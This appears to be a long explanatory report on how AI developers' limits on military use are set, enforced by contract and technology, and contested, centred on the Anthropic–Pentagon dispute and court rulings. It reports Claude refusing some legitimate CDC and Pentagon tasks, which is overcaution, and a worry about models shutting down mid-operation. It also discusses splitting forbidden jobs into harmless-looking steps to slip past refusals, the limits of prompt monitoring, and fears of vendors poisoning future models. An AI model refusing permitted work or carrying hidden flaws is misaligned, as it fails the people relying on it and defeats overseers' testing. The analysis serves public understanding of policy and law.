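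The companies' own statements better support rivalry with China as an explanation. Google cited a "global competition" without naming a country, and Meta presented its exception as a way to help America lead, just after the news that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama. OpenAI did not give this reason in January 2024, but its 2026 principles warned that authoritarian states could gain power if democracies went without advanced AI. Competition with China was already well known in 2018. It may have become more urgent since then, but it is also easier to cite publicly than revenue.

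The war in Ukraine is a weaker explanation. It showed how much armies could do with cheap drones and commercial software, and Hassabis may have had it in mind when he spoke of threats to democratic values. But Google did not mention Ukraine in its post, nor did OpenAI when it explained its new policy. Google kept its list for almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, and OpenAI kept its ban for nearly two.

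OpenAI and Meta changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, so the change of US administration could explain only Google's decision. Google removed its list 15 days after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. But DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the inauguration, so the timing fits competition with China just as well. The Trump administration's influence is much clearer in 2026, when it penalised Anthropic for refusing an "any lawful use" term. By then Google could tell its employees that a refusal carried serious legal and business risks.

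OpenAI's decision to drop its ban on military customers is easiest to explain by the growing usefulness of its models. The ban lost the company little business while armies had no use for a chatbot. By 2023 a Pentagon official was publicly praising the potential of large language models, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for US forces, was considering ChatGPT as an aid to its analysts. But in November 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that most such tools weren't yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. OpenAI therefore dropped the ban after armies had become interested but before they had much to buy. Usefulness explains less about Google, because its image analysis was already useful to the Pentagon in 2018, and its employees objected to that use.

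Each company that relaxed its rules also made it easier for the next to follow. If competitors will supply an army anyway, a company that refuses loses the sale without keeping the technology off the battlefield. Hassabis made a version of this argument in 2025, after OpenAI and Meta had changed their terms, and Google could make it again in 2026 because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use". Google could also have made it in 2018, when Microsoft was ready to take the cloud contract that Google gave up, but thousands of Google's employees were then pressing it to refuse such work, and it had reason to fear losing them. By 2025 it had much less to fear from its staff, and changing its pledge required only rewriting a blog post.

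## How is a limit on military use enforced under a contract?

A company can delete a pledge from its website whenever it likes, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a limit in a contract, and it can bring a legal claim if the customer violates that limit. When the customer is the US government, the claim is mostly for money after the violation. Federal law gives a software vendor hardly any way to make an agency stop, and on a classified network the vendor may never learn of the violation.

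### How a vendor's terms enter a federal purchase

Language models and general-purpose robots usually count as commercial products, because private customers buy them too. Since the 1990s Congress has pushed agencies to buy such products instead of commissioning their own. Under federal purchasing rules, an agency buying software must accept the licence the vendor customarily offers the public, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. An agency that wants a chatbot therefore starts from the vendor's terms, including the usage policy if the terms refer to it.

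The vendor attaches its terms to its offer, and the contracting officer, who has authority to commit the government, accepts the offer, perhaps without reading the terms. In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), a case about translation software the Army had bought in Afghanistan, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes with the Pentagon, held that the vendor's licence could bind the Army even though the contracting officer had never seen it. This applied so long as the vendor offered other buyers the same terms and the terms broke no federal law. A soldier who clicks "I agree" on a website generally has no authority to commit the government.

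Federal law overrides some of the vendor's terms. An agency can't promise to cover a vendor's legal costs without limit, because that would commit money Congress has not provided. Federal law also replaces the state law that the vendor chose, and disputes go to federal tribunals. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts used across the government, has gone further by barring suppliers, in its standard commercial terms, from revoking or suspending the government's rights on their own initiative. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must pursue a formal claim and keep fulfilling the contract in the meantime.

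If a federal agency bought Spot, Boston Dynamics could keep its ban on weapons, because no general rule entitles an agency to arm every robot it buys. But the agency would not have to pay the company's legal costs, as Boston Dynamics' terms require of customers. If the purchase were on GSA's terms, the company would probably also lose the right to disable a misused robot on its own authority.

A standard order of precedence settles conflicts between the documents in the contract. The schedule, which lists what the government is buying, ranks first, and the software licence ranks well below it. If the schedule describes a task that the licence forbids, the schedule takes precedence. A vendor that wants to keep its limit therefore has to read the agency's description of the work as carefully as its own terms.

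According to MSLaw, a law firm's blog, the Pentagon issued exceptions to more than half the parts of its purchasing rules, effective 1 February 2026. It posted them as memoranda and left the codified text unchanged. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* reissued the chapter on commercial products in this way, so section numbers in older guides may be out of date.

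### Resellers and integrators

AI developers often sell to the government through other companies. A cloud provider may host the model, an integrator may build it into a larger system, and a reseller may hold the contract with the agency. A limit in the developer's terms binds the agency only if each of these companies passes it on, which lawyers call flow-down. If the integrator leaves the limit out, the agency has not agreed to it, and the developer's complaint is against the integrator, a company it sells through.

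Even a limit that is passed on to the agency may be hard for the developer to enforce. The law on contract disputes with the government covers companies that have a contract with it, so a subcontractor normally has to persuade the main contractor to bring a claim on its behalf. Avue Technologies, a software company, supplied the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller and later claimed that the agency had broken Avue's end-user licence. A board of contract appeals dismissed the claim because Avue had no procurement contract of its own. In 2024 the Federal Circuit ordered the board to hear the case, ruling that Avue only had to make a serious allegation that it had such a contract. The court did not decide whether a licence passed on through a reseller is a procurement contract.

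The government also tries to pass its conditions on to AI developers through the companies that build on their models. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. A clause that GSA drafted in March 2026 would have made the company responsible for the conduct of the AI developer behind its tool, even though it had bought access to the model on click-through terms it could not negotiate. A small firm in that position can't get the developer to drop a limit on use, so it can't promise the government that the limit won't apply.

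### What a vendor can claim

A contractor that thinks an agency has broken a contract must first send a written claim to the contracting officer, an employee of that agency. If the claim exceeds $100,000, the contractor must certify that it is accurate and made in good faith. The officer normally has 60 days to decide or, for a claim over $100,000, to set a date for a decision. The contractor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year.

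These tribunals can award money and interpret the contract, but they generally can't order an army to stop using a product. The government can be sued only where Congress has allowed it, and for contracts Congress has mostly allowed claims for money.

Copyright law would normally offer a stronger remedy, because an owner can ask a court to stop an infringer. But a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, removes that option when the infringer is the United States or a contractor acting with its authorisation or consent. The owner can then only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". Congress developed the rule for patents, partly so that patent owners could not block arms production during the First World War, and extended it to copyright in 1960. A vendor therefore can't use copyright to stop an authorised integrator from running its software for the Pentagon.

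Such a claim can succeed and still bring in far less than the company sought. The US Navy copied 3D graphics software made by Bitmanagement, a German company, onto more than 400,000 computers without using the tracking tool that was supposed to count the users. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that the Navy's permission had depended on using the tool, so the copying was infringement. Bitmanagement had asked for tens of millions of dollars, but the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, based mainly on what the two sides would have agreed to for the Navy's actual use. The Federal Circuit upheld that award in 2025.

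The Navy had made copies, but a unit that uses a properly installed model for a forbidden purpose may not have copied anything without permission. Courts may treat the limit as an ordinary contractual promise, as the ruling on World of Warcraft bots suggests, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects a model's weights. So the vendor would probably have to rely on contract law.

### A forbidden use on a classified network

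Suppose a developer supplies a language model to a cloud company, which runs it on a classified Pentagon network. The developer's terms forbid mass surveillance of Americans, and the cloud company's contract with the Pentagon repeats the ban. The developer then learns from a newspaper that a military unit has been feeding Americans' location records into the model.

At this point the developer has only an article with anonymous sources. It can't see the prompts. Cloud company employees with security clearances may know what happened, but they could go to prison for passing on classified details. The developer can ask the Pentagon, which may decline to confirm or deny the report. Even asking carries some risk. An Anthropic executive commented to another defence software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and the Pentagon later cited the comment among its reasons for distrusting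 Anthropic, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

A lawsuit might not produce evidence that the military broke a contractual limit on use, because the government can refuse to disclose state secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies were in a dispute with the Pentagon over a cancelled stealth aircraft. They argued that the government had caused their delays by withholding technical information, and the government said that litigating the point would expose secrets. The Supreme Court ruled that if secrecy prevents a court from deciding such a defence, the court should leave both sides where they were when they came to court. If a court applied the same rule to a developer's claim that the military had broken a limit on use, the developer would recover nothing.

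Even if the evidence comes out, the developer needs the cloud company to make the claim, because the cloud company holds the contract with the Pentagon. The cloud company would have to accuse one of its largest customers on behalf of a supplier. It has good reason to reply that it passed on the ban, as promised, and has no further responsibility. The Pentagon could also dispute the wording, arguing that records of 5,000 people near a military base are not "mass" surveillance, or that the unit was protecting the base rather than watching the people.

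Even if a developer proves a breach, it may struggle to prove damages. If the Pentagon pays $5 million a year and the developer would have charged $6 million for a licence without the ban, its loss is arguably $1 million. But a developer that refuses on principle to sell this use at any price has no such figure. It could try to show that news of the breach drove away other customers, but this is hard to prove, and the resulting loss is even harder to calculate. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one that serves only as a punishment.

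The developer may care more about ending the arrangement than about the money. Standard terms for commercial purchases require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. A serious enough breach by the government can excuse the contractor from continuing, but a contractor that stops work and then fails to prove the breach is in default, and agencies will consider that default when it next bids. In a dispute over military use, the developer would have to prove the breach with secret evidence. The Pentagon, by contrast, can end the contract for its own convenience at any time and pay for the work done so far.

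Outside the contract, the developer can decline to renew, complain to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress, or go to the press. Going public became riskier in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a company from covered defence work. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), submitted by four associations, protested that the government had turned a disagreement about commercial terms into a security finding, and warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Anthropic later lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

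A contractual limit has most of its effect before anyone breaches it. Military lawyers read contracts, and a cautious officer may drop a plan that the contract forbids. An employee who objects to a plan can also cite a plain prohibition. It is hard to know how often this happens, because abandoned plans rarely leave a public trace.

### What technology can enforce

A vendor that can't rely on the courts to enforce its limit on military use may try to build the limit into the product. How well that works depends on who runs the computers.

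| Means | On the vendor's own servers | On a customer's closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work, imperfectly | Work, imperfectly, if the supplied model still has them |
| Monitoring of prompts | The vendor can flag or block misuse | The customer keeps the records |
| Suspending an account | Works at once | The vendor has nothing to switch off |
| Withholding updates | Works | Stops new models, but the old one keeps running |

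Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this training stays in effect wherever the model runs. But the model will also refuse some legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. National security customers get a dedicated version, Claude Gov, partly because of such refusals.

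Refusals also work poorly for enforcing limits that depend on how a model's answer is used. If an officer asks a model to rank ten vehicles by how closely they resemble missile launchers, the model can't tell whether a person will study the list or a drone will attack the first vehicle on it. A customer can also split a forbidden job into steps that each look harmless. Training can stop a model from helping with an openly stated plan for mass surveillance, but it can't do much about an undisclosed one.

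Monitoring could catch some violations, because patterns emerge over many requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. According to the court, Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. A contract could still have the Pentagon's inspector general review the records and tell the vendor only whether the Pentagon had kept to the limit. The Pentagon could then avoid showing the vendor any secrets, though the vendor would have to trust the inspector general.

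When a service runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor's simplest remedy is to suspend the customer's account, but it cannot do this on a closed network. The court found that Anthropic could neither see nor block the Pentagon's use of Claude. The White House memorandum of June 2026 would also hinder a vendor that tried to build in a remote off switch.

A switch that works automatically can also be defeated. In *Blueport Co. v. United States* (2008), an Air Force sergeant had written a personnel program at home and given it an expiry date. When he refused to hand over the source code, the Air Force had a contractor alter the program to run for longer. Blueport, which had acquired the rights, sued under copyright law and the law against breaking digital locks. The Federal Circuit held that the government had not consented to be sued over digital locks, and that the copyright claim failed because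 of the sergeant's position in the Air Force. A civilian vendor would have a stronger copyright claim but would face the same bar on suing over digital locks.

The vendor's remaining leverage is that it can withhold its next model. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like a word processor. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver that in its place. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test every model before they approve it, so a vendor could hardly add a new restriction unnoticed. It can openly decline to deliver a model, however, and within months this would affect a customer that always wants the newest one. The threat is weaker if a rival's model is about as good and the customer's systems allow it to switch.

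### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft showed in 2025 what a vendor can do when it runs the computers its customer uses. That August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. A few months earlier, the company had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and said it found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

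Microsoft ordered a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith had argued in 2018 that a company keeps its influence by staying in the military market, and Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other services and to work on Israel's cybersecurity.

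Although the ministry's data was on Microsoft's servers, the company first learned of the problem from journalists. Because it had promised its customers privacy, Microsoft did not read the ministry's files during the review. It examined its own accounts, internal documents and staff messages instead. These showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was buying AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

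The recordings survived Microsoft's withdrawal. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance and caused the unit some trouble and expense, but Palestinians' calls were probably no more private afterwards.

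Microsoft decided for itself that the customer had broken the rules and cut off the service without waiting for a court. A supplier to the US government might not be free to do that, because GSA's standard terms would require it to file a claim and keep the service running.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the option that Microsoft used. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian and the same two partners described leaked documents about its terms. According to their report, the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service, and would face financial penalties if they did. Israeli officials had reportedly worried that employees or shareholders would press the companies to pull out.

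Google had said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That statement and the leaked terms can both be accurate, because a ministry may have promised to obey rules that Google has promised not to enforce by cutting off its service. Google could still object, or perhaps sue for damages, but it would have given up the one quick remedy.

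If Unit 8200 did take its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, Amazon could hardly have done what Microsoft did. The Israeli government had in effect protected itself against a supplier acting on ethical objections, by writing that protection into a tender that two of the largest cloud companies wanted to win. The Pentagon is one of the few other customers with that much bargaining power.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

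In his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (9 January 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary responsible for purchasing 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

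The rule about accepting vendors' customary licences applies only to licences that meet the agency's needs. Hegseth in effect declared that a licence with military limits does not meet them, so the order does not need to override the rule. A vendor can keep its limits, but then it cannot sell to the Pentagon.

Illegal use would still breach such a term, so the vendor in the worked example could complain if the surveillance broke the law. But it would have to prove the illegality as well as the facts. The vendor would also depend on rules that the customer helps to write, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

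Other parts of the memorandum weaken the technical means of enforcement. Hegseth wants program managers to buy AI systems with replaceable parts and enough documentation for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace a vendor that withholds its next model. But he also wants vendors to supply new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion in future purchases. That requirement makes the military more dependent on vendors than it would be if it accepted older models.

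The memorandum covers contracts for "AI services" but does not define the term. A subscription to a language model clearly qualifies. A robot dog with its own navigation software might count as equipment rather than a service, in which case Boston Dynamics could keep selling Spot to the Army without dropping the company's weapons ban.

The 180 days ran out on 8 July 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause. In October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued templates for AI purchases. According to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, these implement a different order from President Trump, which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper's account does not mention "any lawful use". The Pentagon has meanwhile obtained that term by negotiating with individual companies. This may suit it well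 enough, since only a handful of companies make the models it wants.

### The civilian clause

GSA wrote a version for the rest of the government, and this one went through public comment. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, so a vendor could not have withdrawn the licence after a breach. The draft would also have put the clause into the schedule, at the top of the order of precedence, where it would override any usage policy.

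The draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. A vendor would apparently have had to remove a filter between the user and the model, but could have kept a refusal that the model had learned in training. This distinction would have been hard to defend, since either can block the same request. The draft restricted human review of government data and forbade vendors to use that data in their business decisions, so a vendor that came across a violation in the prompts might have broken the contract by acting on it.

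Under the draft, a vendor could restore its limits only if the agency agreed to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order. An agency with no interest in weapons could have accepted a ban on them, but it was not required to.

GSA narrowed its proposed clause after companies objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped the "any lawful" licence and limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. Under this wording, a vendor's limit on military use would matter only if an agency ordered work that the limit forbade, and the vendor would see the description of that work before signing.

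The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its purchasing regulation, so it can be used immediately while formal rulemaking follows (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Will's account of the last round of changes does not mention any return of the "any lawful" licence. But the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy therefore applies only where it does not contradict the clause.

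The final text adds a definition that may matter for enforcement. "Government usage context" means records created by the government's use of a model that reveal how the government works or allow inferences about its non-public activities. Microsoft's evidence about the Israeli ministry's use of its storage and AI services was similar. If the clause protects such records in the way the March draft protected government data, a vendor that noticed a suspicious pattern in an agency's usage could not act on it.

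In practice, the clause reaches beyond civilian agencies, because military units also buy through GSA's contracts. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, and contracting officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts. The clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the vendor fixed a problem with the model's performance.

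## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its limits?

For about two years the Pentagon used Claude under terms that forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and kept buying more. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, found no sign in the government's records that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

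### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same demand of all AI vendors in his January memorandum. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

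Amodei gave Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The first objection could stop applying as models improve, but the second probably becomes stronger, because a more capable model can piece together more about each person.

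Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also defended the limits on principle, saying that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values".

The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". He also objected that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since a ban with exceptions permits more than a flat ban. Michael later described it as a demand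 for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His practical concern is reasonable, because a commander can hardly pause an attack to call a supplier. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

The argument soon became public. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave The New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports used unnamed sources to describe both sides' positions, and in otherwise polite emails, Michael and Amodei each complained about the "noise".

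### A question about the Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports later said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned whether the use was proper, but Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

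The evidence does not show exactly what the executive asked. Lin noted that the question might have been about whether Claude could do the work, whether the work was moral or legal, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection. Michael wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" what the Pentagon had done, so Anthropic was not enforcing either limit. He saw the episode as a warning that a supplier who asked about one operation might interfere with the next.

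### The deadline of 27 February

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

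Lin later thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. That slightly overstates the conflict, since the Pentagon could need the software and still distrust the company. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would make little sense if the aim was to prevent sabotage.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

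The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for their civilian work.

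Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The two sides were still negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies.

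### Michael's case against Anthropic

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role and used the talks for publicity, becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned a use that their own terms allowed, during active military operations. In Michael's view, this had turned a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat to national security.

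Michael also gave technical reasons. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic could also disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits.

The evidence did not support that last claim. The district court found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivery. The government gradually changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future model. They also conceded that Anthropic's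 technology was no riskier than that of other AI developers.

The concern about future models is partly valid, because testers can try only a sample of situations and might miss a rare refusal. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Any developer, including one that had accepted "all lawful uses", could also hide something in a model. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

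### Customers and contractors

Some agencies acted on Trump's order within hours. GSA suspended Claude on a platform it runs for other agencies, and State Department officials were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude.

Defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began assessing whether to replace it. Another Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with the company. Trade associations told the district court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. Contractors can stop using Claude in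 their offices fairly quickly, but they may not know which parts of their software were written with its help.

Anthropic expected the measures, if they stood, to cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because she had blocked the measures before her in March. Her reasoning is fair for Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. But a second designation, which was not before her, stayed in force throughout, so the growth does suggest that Anthropic could survive losing its Pentagon business.

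### Two laws, two lawsuits

Hegseth had based his determination on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each separately on 9 March. It filed the challenge involving the older law in Lin's court in San Francisco. The newer law lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

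| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
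| Ruling in 2026 | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

The early rulings conflicted. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. That designation therefore still barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

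Most outside briefs in the case supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists at least 15 such briefs from late April, including one from OpenAI and Google employees and one from 149 former judges. It lists one supporting the government. The briefs show how widely the case worried people, but they have little bearing on what the 2018 law means.

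### Lin's ruling

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, and she saw no reason to suspect it would turn to sabotage. She reasoned that the law would hardly limit Hegseth if he could designate any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. The secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but his six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The Pentagon's regulations also assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

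On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press as a reason for distrust. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal, while private talks were still cordial. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had failed to do so. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

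Lin's inference that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms is less convincing. Lin based it on the government's stated fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. But Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept the terms, which suggests that signing would have prevented it.

Her other evidence of a pretext is stronger. Two days after Michael described Anthropic as a threat in his memorandum, he told Amodei that a deal was close. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it, according to news reports. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would cooperate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

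Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work without first letting it respond. She thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to Claude. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to prohibit contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The company lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

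Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed the only brief for the government in the other case, agreed with Lin that courts should be able to review national security decisions. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses.

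### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Two of the three appeals judges accepted something close to Thayer's argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They gave the words of the 2018 law their ordinary dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a use is "to decline to grant or allow" it. These definitions appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

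On that reading, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intent. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The company said it had no back door or remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use models that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in the New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

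This reasoning depends on a link between Anthropic's refusal of two uses in its contract and its ability to train a future Claude to refuse them. The Pentagon offered some evidence of refusals, telling the court that Claude had already refused tasks for both the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Courthouse News. But an accidental refusal that a developer then fixes, as Anthropic did for the disease agency, is different from a plan to disable a weapon system. A developer that accepts every lawful use might also deliver a model that sometimes refuses tasks.

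The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder measure. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its advocacy.

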